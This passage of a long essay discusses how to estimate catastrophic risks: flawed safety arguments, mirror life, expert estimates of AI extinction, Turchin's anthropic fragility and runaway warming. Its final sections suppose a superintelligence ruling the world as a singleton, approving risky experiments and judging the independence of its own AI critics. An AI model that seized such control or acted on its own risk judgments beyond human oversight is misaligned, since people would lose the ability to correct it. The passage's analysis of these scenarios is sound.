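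Calculating an even smaller risk would make almost no difference to the overall estimate. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who had analysed black holes at the LHC with Giddings, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. With the same allowance for mistakes, the overall risk would still be one in a billion. Lowering that estimate would require a more reliable argument or reasons to expect safety even if the argument fails.

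To gauge how often such arguments are wrong, Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that found a raw retraction rate of 6 in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors could be higher, though physics may be more reliable than biomedicine.

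"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible mistakes in a risk assessment into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his time did not include radioactivity. Castle Bravo's designers had an adequate theory but an inadequate model of the bomb. A Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units in its calculations and another expected metric ones. The chance that the whole argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculation is correct. Long arguments are vulnerable even if each step is reliable. The analysis of strangelets by Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of error overall.

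One example in Ord and colleagues' paper is more doubtful. They describe the neglect of selection effects as a demonstrated flaw in the safety case for RHIC. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw. Anyone who accepts Thomas's argument will question whether that correction was needed. Kent's discovery that physicists had misread their risk limits is a less controversial example of a flawed safety case.

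P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, is the hardest number to estimate. A flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger, so this probability may still be tiny. In effect, one has to return to one's prior, which is what one would have believed without the argument. Ord and colleagues instead work backwards from an acceptable loss. If a collider may cause at most 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, and its safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, P(X | not A) must be below 0.15%. They thought that showing the probability is this low needed a substantive argument of its own.

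In general, doubt about a calculation can lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but if the calculated risk is one in a trillion, almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that their formula doesn't forbid acts like dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping one is safe. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, they say, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If their method raises a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, someone who thinks the method has a 90% chance of being wrong should still put the risk at about one in ten million.

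The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues credit Giddings and Mangano with taking this approach by combining three arguments in their case against dangerous black holes. The gain is smaller when the arguments rely on the same theory, because one error in it could undermine them all.

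### Mirror life

Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Many of these molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

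With no trials, Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance of disaster the first time, which is just the average of its prior. There are also no near misses to study and, as far as anyone knows, no natural record like that of cosmic rays. Most experts think mirror life doesn't exist on Earth, although *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* acknowledges that this isn't certain. If mirror microbes had often appeared in the past and died out, their failure would be reassuring, but if ordinary life has never encountered them, its survival is no evidence that they are safe.

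That leaves arguments from mechanism, and one of these, first made in favour of mirror life, has already become an argument against it. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that George Church and Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a self-contained system for experiments and industry, because it would not interact with other organisms and they could not infect or degrade it. But an organism that nothing can infect or break down might also be very hard to stop if it escaped.

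In December 2024 a group of 38 researchers warned of this danger in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* summarises their recommendation that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Several of the researchers had previously seen making such organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They estimated that the capability was at least a decade away.

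The concern about infection is that immune systems may fail to recognise mirror bacteria. The first line of defence responds to molecules with particular shapes, and *Microbial Primer* explains that the mirror versions are unlikely to fit its receptors. White blood cells would also have trouble finding, engulfing and digesting mirror bacteria. Some antimicrobial substances work regardless of handedness, but it is unclear what would make the body produce them without the usual signals.

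Some evidence points the other way. The anthrax bacterium has a capsule made of mirror-form amino acids, and *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine that produced antibodies against the capsule. However, this immune response did not involve T cells, and relying on it alone would probably be unwise. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, cites British scientific advisers as saying that the structure that hides mirror bacteria from the immune system might also make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells.

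Whether mirror bacteria could spread in the wild is a separate question. They would have fewer usable nutrients than ordinary bacteria, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues studied this handicap with mathematical population models. They concluded that competition and scarce nutrients would restrict the growth of mirror bacteria in a wide range of conditions, and that an invasion was highly unlikely in realistic ones.

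Critics objected that the preprint neglects what kills bacteria. Viruses and predators control bacterial numbers in many environments, and mirror bacteria might escape both. Suppose ordinary bacteria reproduce and die at a rate of 1.0 per day, with viruses and predators causing 0.8 of the deaths. Mirror bacteria that reproduce at only 0.3 per day, but die only from other causes at 0.2 per day, would double about once a week. If viruses and predators caused just 0.1 of the deaths, the mirror bacteria would die at 0.9 per day and disappear. Whether mirror bacteria could survive may therefore depend on the environment, and they would need only one suitable environment to become established.

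Doubt changes a reassuring risk estimate by a much larger factor than it changes an alarming one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ecological model puts the risk of catastrophe from a release at one in a million. If the model has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 1%, the overall risk is about 0.1%, or 1,000 times higher. Now suppose that an alarming argument puts the risk at 20%. If that argument has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 0.1%, the overall risk is still about 10%, half the original estimate.

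Policy makers do not need a precise risk estimate to decide that creating mirror bacteria is a bad idea, because people can pursue many of the expected benefits without them. Mirror-image drugs, for example, could last longer in the body, and making them doesn't require a living mirror cell. However, one speaker at a symposium described in *Mirror life at the crossroads* argued that synthesising mirror life would greatly speed up work on new drugs and materials.

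*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) favours preventing anyone, anywhere from creating mirror life. It recommends that the United States start early on laws and treaties, which take a long time, and not depend heavily on countermeasures after a release. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders have already said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life. Such measures make sense if a release would be irreversible, because a first failure might leave no chance to try again.

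### Expert estimates of extinction from AI

For advanced AI, even the mechanism of a possible disaster is uncertain, so analysts often ask experts for a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends relying on such judgements by comparing them with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The engineers had no large trials to consult either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When a decision is unavoidable, people have to use imprecise and contested probabilities.

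In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, was 0.38%, about eight times lower. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. A combined estimate also depends on the type of average used, since the ordinary average of the two medians is 1.7% and the geometric average is 1.1%.

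Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which estimate of extinction risk from AI is better. The experts' figure implies a 97% chance of avoiding extinction from AI until then, and the superforecasters' implies 99.62%, so survival would favour the lower risk estimate by only 1.03 to 1. Ord and colleagues suggest a more practical test based on whether the reasoning behind an estimate also predicts the right number of smaller, more common disasters. Forecasters who disagree about extinction could state how many serious but limited AI accidents they expect each year and compare those predictions with what happens.

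## Whether past luck leaves the present more fragile

The danger of a human action can depend on the state of the planet. A stable climate might absorb emissions that would tip a fragile one into disaster. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, argues that the anthropic shadow gives us reason to expect the planet to be fragile, a condition he calls anthropic fragility. If we are here only because a sterilizing catastrophe happened not to occur, it may be long overdue, and a small human action could trigger it, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon.

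Turchin is not very worried about the natural danger by itself. He estimates that the bias shortens Earth's future habitability by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. In his toy example, the Earth's core contains a natural nuclear reactor with a 50% chance of exploding and sterilizing the surface in any 100 million years. Earth would have had one chance in 35 trillion of lasting 4.5 billion years, but would still have an even chance of lasting another 100 million. If the reactor had a 50% chance of exploding in any 10 million years instead, the chance of Earth lasting until now would be about one in 10¹³⁵, but its expected future would be only ten times shorter. He worries more that someone might send a probe into the core and set off the reactor early.

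### Memoryless and accumulating hazards

A memoryless hazard has the same chance of striking in every period, whatever happened before. Nearby supernovae are roughly like this. If the chance is known to be 10% per period, a planet that has survived 50 periods by luck faces the same risk in the next period as a planet entering its first.

In an accumulating hazard, stress builds until something breaks. Turchin's examples include forest fires, very large earthquakes and vast eruptions of basalt lava. Suppose stress rises by one unit per period on each of 1,000 planets, and each planet is equally likely to break at any level between 50 and 150. The last column of the table gives the danger if people suddenly add five units.

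| Stress so far | Planets left | Chance of breaking in the next period | Chance of breaking if people add five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 900 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 500 | 2% | 10% |
| 140 | 100 | 10% | 50% |

Every surviving planet has the same record of no catastrophe so far, although the danger differs greatly between planets. Turchin is therefore right that a clean record can hide a growing danger. But an observer on Mars who could measure the stress on Earth would calculate the same risk as someone living here, so the danger doesn't come from a selection effect.

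In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter contrasted a tank with a plane. A tank may survive a dozen battles because every shot happened to miss, and it will then do as well in the next battle as any other tank. A plane full of holes may fly well and still crash on landing. Turchin agreed that fragility depends on the mechanism. He saw no such mechanism for gamma-ray bursts, but thought one could exist for vacuum decay, supervolcanoes and the climate, because people can affect them. However, a hazard that people can affect has not necessarily been building up stress, just as a tank that can be fired at is not necessarily damaged.

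Turchin's own comparisons mix the two kinds of hazard. In another discussion, he likened the Earth to a used car that has run 300,000 miles. If only one car in 1,000 gets that far, the chance of still running halves about every 30,000 miles, so the car probably has about 30,000 miles left. He added that it would fall apart if someone tried a stunt in it. But constant halving describes a memoryless hazard, under which the car is as sound as when it was new and even then had only about a 50% chance of lasting 30,000 miles. We expect an old car to fall apart because we know that its parts wear out, which we can't infer from its low odds of lasting this long.

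Turchin's example of an old man does involve wear. A 90-year-old lives alone on an island, and ages at death follow a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of ten years. He has an even chance of dying within about four years, and a fall he would once have survived could now kill him. But to know this he has to know how people age, which Turchin lets him learn by watching animals. We would need similar knowledge about planets before concluding that ours is worn out.

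### How many surviving planets are fragile

Suppose half of all Earth-like planets are fragile and half are sturdy, and that only 1% of the fragile ones last as long as Earth has, while all the sturdy ones do. Out of 1,000 planets, five fragile ones and 500 sturdy ones survive, so the probability that a surviving planet is fragile is 5/505, or about 1%. This is the general argument that survival is evidence of safety, applied to fragility.

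The result changes if nearly all planets are fragile. Turchin imagines 10,000 planets that each have a 1% chance of surviving and ten that are certain to survive. About 100 of the first group and all ten of the second survive, so about 91% of the survivors got through by luck. He uses this example to answer critics who appeal to the self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more observers. He accepts that this assumption counts against extreme dangers, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years, but not against milder ones that threaten almost every habitable planet.

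The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the starting numbers. If fragile planets have a 1% survival rate, most survivors are fragile only if fewer than about one planet in 100 is sturdy. For evidence, Turchin cites a simulation by Toby Tyrrell, who gave thousands of planets random climate feedbacks and tested whether each stayed habitable for three billion years. Tyrrell found that both chance and stabilizing mechanisms played a part. From this, Turchin infers that planets that survived by luck typically had a 10% chance of doing so. If the risk were constant over time, such a planet would have a half-life of more than a billion years, which gives little reason to think it is about to fail.

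Turchin also argues that if life had to evolve through very improbable steps, we probably escaped disaster against similar odds, just as the owner of an expensive house probably has an expensive car. Difficult steps do make it likely that inhabited planets stayed habitable for a long time. But a much larger share of sturdy planets than of fragile ones stay habitable that long, so this isn't a reason to think that ours was fragile and got lucky.

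His case would be helped more by another of his hypotheses, that ice ages may have favored adaptable animals, so intelligence may appear mainly where the climate is unstable. If surviving fragile planets were 100 times as likely as sturdy ones to produce intelligent life, the 1% in the first example would become about 50%. However, no measurement supports such a large factor, and a climate that moves in and out of ice ages isn't necessarily close to overheating.

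The claim also stands if fragility never reduced the chance of survival. Suppose fragile planets have a weakness that only a machine could expose. Fragile and sturdy planets then survive equally often, and the probability that ours is fragile stays at 50% however old it is. That would be a good reason for caution about actions with no natural precedent. But the fragile planets were never in danger before someone built the machine, so our survival would not have been lucky and there would be no anthropic shadow. If natural events could have exposed the weakness, our survival is evidence against it, and that evidence is stronger the more luck we would have needed to survive with it.

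A stress that became high only recently is an intermediate case. Most of Earth's record would come from a safer time and provide little evidence about the present.

Turchin also answers Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who argued that if early humans could have become observers, selection would not seriously distort the evidence from our long survival. He replies that only people who can think about the anthropic shadow count as observers, and such people have existed in significant numbers for only about 50 years. This is another narrow reference class that needs a defence. He also applies his scepticism inconsistently, since he accepts that reaching 75 years without a nuclear war makes it unlikely that such wars typically come after only ten.

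### Runaway warming

Turchin's main example is the climate, which could overheat in two ways. In a moist greenhouse, water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes, so the planet gradually loses its oceans. In a full runaway greenhouse, the oceans evaporate and the surface heats to about 1,400 kelvin (about 1,100°C).

He notes that Earth has been 15°C warmer than now and that a moist greenhouse would be about 45°C warmer, which suggests a tipping point in between. He divides both figures by ten to allow for anthropic fragility. This puts the tipping point at 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, which we could reach this century. But the factor of ten comes from comparing past and future lifespans in years, and his argument gives little reason to apply it to degrees. He defends the step by comparing the climate to an overstretched spring, which requires several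 simplifying assumptions.

One commenter on Turchin's post tried to reconstruct the estimate. Suppose Earth was once 18°C warmer than now and had a 0.1% chance of getting through without a catastrophe. If the chance of escaping falls exponentially with temperature, the average further warming needed to trigger one is 18/ln(1,000), or 2.6°C. If the chance was 50%, it is 26°C. Turchin called 0.1% reasonable but admitted the number was hard to estimate. The commenter measured this further warming from today's temperature. In an exponential model, however, it should be added to the 18°C that Earth has already survived, so even with a 0.1% chance, the tipping point would be on average about 20.6°C above today's temperature, if conditions are comparable.

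Turchin denies that past warm periods are reassuring. About 55 million years ago, in the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, temperatures rose by about 8°C and later returned to normal. He argues that this episode might have had a 99% chance of leading to runaway warming, because nobody would be here to observe that outcome. But Earth's recovery would then have been about 100 times less likely than under a theory that made it almost certain, so the recovery is strong evidence against his suggestion.

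His other reply is better. By some estimates, seafloor deposits called methane hydrates may now hold ten times as much methane as they did then, and humans are warming the planet unusually quickly. Methane doesn't last long in the atmosphere, so a fast release would raise its concentration more than a slow one. These differences could make past warm periods a poor guide, but they would matter just as much if there were no anthropic shadow.

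Turchin also relied on a climate model from *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing* (2016), in which a simulated planet covered in water became a moist greenhouse when carbon dioxide reached 1,520 parts per million. Burning all fossil fuels could raise Earth's level to about 1,600. But the commenter who had reconstructed Turchin's estimate pointed out that the simulated planet started about 6°C warmer than Earth. In a different version of the model, Earth's climate was stable at 4,480 parts per million but unstable at 8,960. Turchin then recalculated the tipping point as 9 to 10°C above the pre-industrial temperature, at least twice his original estimate.

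According to current physics, a full runaway greenhouse is very unlikely. A warmer planet normally radiates more heat to space, which stops the warming. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain why this fails in a thick, steamy atmosphere. Heat escapes only from the upper layers, whose temperature no longer depends on the surface temperature, and this limits how much the planet can radiate. A planet that absorbs more sunlight than this limit will keep heating until its oceans are gone. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) gives published values of 280 to 310 watts per square metre for the limit, while Earth absorbs about 239. Carbon dioxide traps outgoing heat but adds no sunlight, so it can't close this gap directly. Less cloud or ice could narrow it, because the planet would reflect less light.

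Most estimates therefore place the danger in the distant future, when the Sun will be brighter. In the three-dimensional model in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013), the runaway greenhouse begins at a global average of 375 watts of incoming sunlight per square metre, compared with about 340 today. Estimates for the moist greenhouse vary more. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) describes one study in which the climate stayed stable with sunlight 15.5% stronger than now, and a later study with the same model in which it shifted abruptly at 12.5%.

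In 2009 the climate scientist James Hansen wrote that burning all fossil fuels, including tar sands and tar shale, would make a Venus-like outcome "a dead certainty". But *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), which he co-wrote, concludes that no plausible human emissions could cause a full runaway greenhouse effect, although a "low-end" one is conceivable.

Scientists are less sure that emissions could never cause a moist greenhouse. According to *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025), some studies suggest it could begin at a carbon dioxide pressure of six millibars (nearly 6,000 parts per million), though the threshold is debated. That concentration is about six times the level Turchin cites for 2100 in a worst-case scenario. *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets*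 (2019) finds a threshold at an average surface temperature of 47°C when stronger sunlight causes the warming. A dissenting preprint, *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025), considers a greenhouse catastrophe possible if warming releases carbon from methane hydrates and other unstable stores.

A smaller jump may be more plausible. Chavez, Rombouts and Ghil (2026), in *A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism*, built a simple model in which high emissions push the climate into a stable state about 10°C warmer than now. In the model, algae darken the ice on land, so it absorbs more sunlight, and plants that can't adapt to the heat take up less carbon. The model leaves out regional differences, and the researchers warn against placing too much confidence in it. Life survived Earth's earlier hothouse periods, so geologists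 can study their traces.

Some scientists also believe that life helps keep the climate stable, an idea known as the Gaia hypothesis. Turchin replies that the apparent stability could be a series of lucky accidents, and that any real self-regulation has limits that unprecedented human actions might exceed. The point about limits is reasonable, but it would apply even if the past stability were not due to luck.

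### Evidence that would decide a case

Smaller events of the same kind can help show whether a hazard accumulates. If a volcano's eruptions are memoryless and come every 100 years on average, about 5% of the gaps will be longer than 300 years, and a long gap does not make an eruption more likely. If nearly all the gaps last between 80 and 120 years, stress is probably building up, and 130 quiet years should cause concern. Measurements of the magma and its pressure could then show how close the volcano is to erupting. This evidence is only indirect for an eruption that could kill everyone, because the largest eruptions may have a different mechanism from small ones.

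For the climate, the most useful evidence would be how much methane the hydrates contain, how quickly warming could release it, and how clouds behave in hot, humid air. Goldblatt and Watson suggest that high climate sensitivity, meaning a large rise in temperature for a given increase in greenhouse gases, might provide a warning. As the planet approached its radiation limit, each further degree of warming would send less additional heat to space. Turchin objects that scientists test their estimates of sensitivity against past climates, which are subject to survival bias. But satellites can measure outgoing heat and laboratories can measure how water vapour absorbs it, and neither measurement relies on records of past climates.

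These measurements also matter for choosing a response. Turchin recommends research into emergency ways to cool the planet, including starting large forest fires with nuclear weapons so that the smoke blocks sunlight. Starting such fires because of a mistaken estimate could itself cause a disaster, so a government would need physical evidence of an approaching threshold before considering it.

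## Whether a superintelligence could correct these estimates

A superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, could check every calculation behind these risk estimates and build much better models of volcanoes, climates and pathogens. How much this would help depends on why an estimate is uncertain. Better reasoning can correct a misused formula, but it can't recover the evidence lost when erosion removes a crater, and it may not settle which prior to start from. Researchers have written very little about this directly, so most of the argument here extends what they say about human estimators.

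### When a machine has to allow for selection

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues remark that a machine would have to allow for selection effects if its ability to estimate a quantity were correlated with the quantity itself.

An AI that people build exists only if people survived long enough to build it, so its ability to estimate the past rate of human extinction is correlated with that rate. Like us, it can't find human extinction in the time before it existed. This puts it in the same position as Jack, the Earthling in Thomas's example. A machine that had watched the Earth from Mars for a million years would be in Jill's position.

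Once the AI is running, it may be able to record events that no human would survive. If it could maintain its own hardware and power supply, for example, it could record a pandemic that killed everyone. But some events could destroy the AI and leave people alive, such as a solar storm that ruined every computer.

| Event after the AI starts running | Could people find it in their past? | Could an AI that needs people? | Could an AI that can outlast people? |
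|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills everyone | No | No | Yes |
| Solar storm that ruins every computer | Yes | Only if people rebuild it | Only if people rebuild it |
| Vacuum decay | No | No | No |

Thomas's argument implies that these differences shouldn't affect the estimate. Imagine 1,000 planets where an AI started running ten centuries ago and the chance of human extinction is 10% per century. People are still alive on about 349 of them. If the AIs can outlast people, all 1,000 are still running, and 651 have seen people die out. If the AIs need people, only 349 are still running, and all of those have seen people survive. An AI that still has people around it should draw the same conclusion in both cases, because the chance of people surviving ten centuries is 0.9¹⁰ whether or not the AI could have outlasted them. If the AI allows for selection, it must also count its own existence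 as evidence, which cancels the upward correction.

An estimate needs correcting when an accident erases part of the record but leaves someone to read the rest. Suppose a laboratory wipes an AI's logs after every serious accident and restarts it with no memory. The laboratory is ten years old, and the AI finds three years of logs with no accidents. Taken alone, three years without an accident favour an accident rate of 1% a year over one of 10% by 1.3 to 1. But if the AI knows about the wiping, it can infer that an accident happened just before the logs begin. At an accident rate p, the chance of an accident followed by three years without one is p × (1 − p)³, which favours the 10% rate by 7.5 to 1. The AI would have to learn about the wiping from people or another machine, since its own logs contain no trace of it.

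### Too confident or too fearful

A superintelligence should find it easy to fix errors like base-rate neglect, the mistake that Thomas finds in the 2010 argument for the anthropic shadow. Correcting it took some algebra and a careful choice of what to count as evidence, but no new data. However, a system that learned from published papers to raise risk estimates for the anthropic shadow, and did so routinely, would repeat the error on a larger scale.

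Thomas gives a formula for the rate that an observed frequency f would support if one took survival for granted:

f / (Q + (1 − Q) × f).

Suppose a kind of eruption has happened in one century out of 1,000, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each one. The formula gives a rate of about one eruption per 101 centuries, roughly ten times the observed frequency. The risk of a fatal eruption in the next century is 0.89% with the correction and 0.09% without it.

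Suppose a superintelligence could prevent all such eruptions for a century, at a cost worth paying only if the fatal risk is above 0.3%. If the anthropic shadow is real and the system ignores it, the system will leave in place a risk about three times that threshold. If the shadow is not real and the system corrects for it, the system will pay over three times what the protection is worth. An unsure system could average the two risk estimates, weighting each by the probability it gave to that method being right. It would then buy the protection if it gave the correction more than a 26% chance of being right. The thought experiments with guns and planets, which test anthropic rules by what people would do, are reasons to lower that probability.

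Too much fear can also be dangerous, for example if it led a system to try one of Turchin's emergency cooling measures needlessly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem in AI auditing, where auditors can miss a real failure if an estimate is too low, and can raise false alarms or misdirect their effort if it is too high.

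### What better data could add

A superintelligence with robots on the Moon could date craters directly by drilling for rock samples. The evidence for an asteroid shower about 800 million years ago relies partly on crater ages that researchers estimated by counting smaller craters, and samples could show whether the craters really formed at about the same time. Drilling would improve estimates of the largest impacts less, because the Moon has no recent craters from impacts that large.

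Surveys of other planets could add greatly to the 32 billion planet-years of evidence from the rest of the solar system. If telescopes confirmed that 1,000 planets, each five billion years old, had not collapsed into black holes or strange matter, the total would rise to about five trillion planet-years. The 95% upper limit on the rate of such collapses would fall from one per planet every 11 billion years to about one every 1.7 trillion years.

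Estimating how often life dies out is harder, because the survey would need planets where life once existed. Probes could look for fossils on now-dead planets. If they found any, people would have a record that included omnicidal events, as if Wald had been able to inspect the planes that crashed. No similar survey is possible for vacuum decay.

Simulation can partly replace a missing record when scientists understand how a system works. Ordinary simulation is inefficient for rare events because nearly every run ends without one. Dividing the event into stages is more efficient. Suppose a disaster has to pass nine levels of severity, with a 10% chance of reaching each level from the one before, so its overall probability is one in a billion. Scientists can run 1,000 simulations at each level, starting each later batch from runs that reached the level before. Under ideal conditions, these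 9,000 runs estimate the probability to within about 28%. Ordinary simulation would need about 12 billion runs to reach the same precision.

Researchers have begun to apply such methods to AI. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that statistical physics and computational chemistry have many suitable techniques, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* splits the probability of a rare output into stages in this way. Language models suit these methods because researchers can run the system itself as often as they like. For a volcano, they can only run a simulation, and more runs reduce the sampling error without correcting errors in the simulation itself. A billion simulations of the Castle Bravo bomb would have underestimated the explosion if they left out the contribution of lithium-7.

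A lack of large events also makes forecasts hard to check. *EVEREST* (2026) describes an AI model designed to forecast rare events such as powerful solar flares. One limitation is that the strongest flares are extremely scarce, which makes it hard to fit the model to them and to evaluate its forecasts. A more intelligent forecaster would have the same few flares to learn from, but it might understand the Sun well enough to need fewer.

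### Priors and unknown dangers

After 81 years without a nuclear war, different reasonable priors still give extinction risks that differ by a factor of 13. A superintelligence would have the same 81 years of data, but it might know much more about how warning systems fail and how leaders behave in a crisis, and this knowledge could replace part of the prior. Nobody knows how much the estimates would still differ.

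The choice between two rules for self-locating evidence, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), may be even harder to settle. It seems to be what *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a "conceptual" question, one for which we have no accessible true answer to check against and no generally accepted method, though we can make progress by debating arguments. The paper also suggests that people find it easier to judge philosophical arguments than conclusions. If so, a superintelligence might convince people with a new argument, but it still couldn't run an experiment to confirm that it had picked the right rule.

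More than one prior may even be rational. Thomas considers a subjective Bayesian, who allows a wide choice of priors and could say that Jack may treat "I am Jack" as evidence about the eruption rate. Thomas replies that rationality requires Jack to consider being Jack and being Jill equally likely, citing Adam Elga in support of a similar principle and Brian Weatherson against it. If the subjective Bayesian is right, two superintelligences could share all their data, make no calculation errors and still disagree about the risk.

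The choice of rule would matter more to a superintelligence with very large plans. Under SSA, the doomsday argument gets stronger as the possible future gets larger. If the larger possible total were 150 quadrillion humans instead of 150 trillion, our place in the order of births would favour the smaller total by a million to one instead of 1,000 to 1. A system that planned to fill the galaxy with people would have a strong reason to expect its plans to fail if it used SSA, but using SIA would remove that reason.

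A superintelligence could probably list many more dangers than people can, but it could not confirm that its list was complete. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a century ago, the idea that nuclear weapons or climate change could threaten human existence might have seemed extremely implausible. The age of our species still puts an upper limit on the total natural risk, but not on the risk from new technologies, which a superintelligence might invent faster than anyone could study their dangers.

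### A single ruler with its own safety record

Suppose a superintelligence has become a singleton, a single agent that controls the world, and has approved 1,000 risky experiments, none of which caused harm. If each experiment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending all life, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The clean record therefore favours zero risk over a risk of 1 in 1,000 by only about 2.7 to 1.

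Suppose every experiment carries that risk in 1,000 worlds and is harmless in another 1,000. After 1,000 experiments in each world, about 368 of the dangerous worlds are left along with all the safe ones, so 27% of the surviving singletons rule a dangerous world. If they all run another 1,000 experiments, about 233 of the 368 dangerous worlds will be destroyed. Someone who didn't count survival as evidence would put the chance of being in a dangerous world at 50% instead of 27%. Both figures are far too high for a singleton to continue just because it has survived so far.

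Running more trials is impractical. By the 3/n rule, it takes about three billion safe trials to show with 95% confidence that the risk per trial is below one in a billion. At one trial a day, this would take about eight million years. If the risk were exactly one in a billion, the trials would have a 95% chance of causing the disaster. Trials also count only if they are similar enough to the one in question, since a thousand safe collisions at low energy provide little evidence about collisions at an energy nobody has tried.

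A singleton would therefore have to rely mainly on theory, and the formula for flawed arguments would apply to its theories too. One mistake in its physics could affect every approval it gave. A thousand safe experiments would not reveal the mistake if it concerned only conditions none of them had reached.

Independent critics could reduce this danger. Suppose a reviewer overlooks one flaw in ten. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent will all overlook a given flaw one time in 1,000. Three identical copies of an AI may all overlook it one time in ten, the same as a single reviewer. If half of each reviewer's oversights come from training that all three share, they will all overlook about one flaw in 20, 50 times as many as independent reviewers would.

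Human estimators have benefited from outside critics, as the Brookhaven reviewers did from Kent. A singleton could try to create its own critics by training other systems on different data and rewarding them for finding its mistakes. It might be very good at this, but it would have to judge for itself whether the critics were independent enough, and the same blind spot could affect that judgement.

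### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition, such as living without a defence against asteroids. A step risk comes from a particular transition and ends when the transition is complete. Making the transition faster doesn't reduce the risk proportionally, just as running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Creating a superintelligence might be a step risk if the change happened very quickly.

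Long survival records are useful mainly for estimating state risks, because every year of exposure adds evidence. A step that happens once provides a single trial, and surviving it favours a risk of 1% over one of 50% by only 2 to 1. Repeated steps can also add up to a state risk. A singleton that ran one experiment a week, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, would face a risk of about 5% a year.

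The distinction also suggests that an upward correction could make a system reckless. Suppose an invention would end all natural extinction risks, but using it carries a one-off 1 in 1,000 risk of causing extinction. If the natural risk is one in a million per year, waiting 1,000 years is about as dangerous as using the invention now. A century's delay would add a risk of only 1 in 10,000, so the system could reasonably spend that time making the invention safer. If it multiplied the natural risk by ten to correct for the anthropic shadow, the same delay would seem as dangerous as the invention, and the system might use the invention too early.

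### How well current AI systems forecast

Recent tests of AI systems provide some evidence about their calibration, or how well their stated probabilities match what happens, but the tests do not show how a superintelligence would perform.

Calibration can improve quickly when a system learns from real outcomes. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), training a language model this way reduced its calibration error from 0.174 to 0.053. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used panels of language models to estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The researchers hid one result, such as an agent's overall success rate, and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. The calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. In both studies, researchers could check the estimates against many known outcomes, which isn't possible for a catastrophe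 that has never happened.

More capable systems don't always make better forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested 29 language models, partly on simulated worlds from a strategy game. Models with greater general capability were more accurate on yes/no questions, such as whether a civilization's treasury would grow (a rank correlation of +0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1). They were less accurate when they had to give a range for the size of the treasury or a similar quantity far into the future (−0.42).

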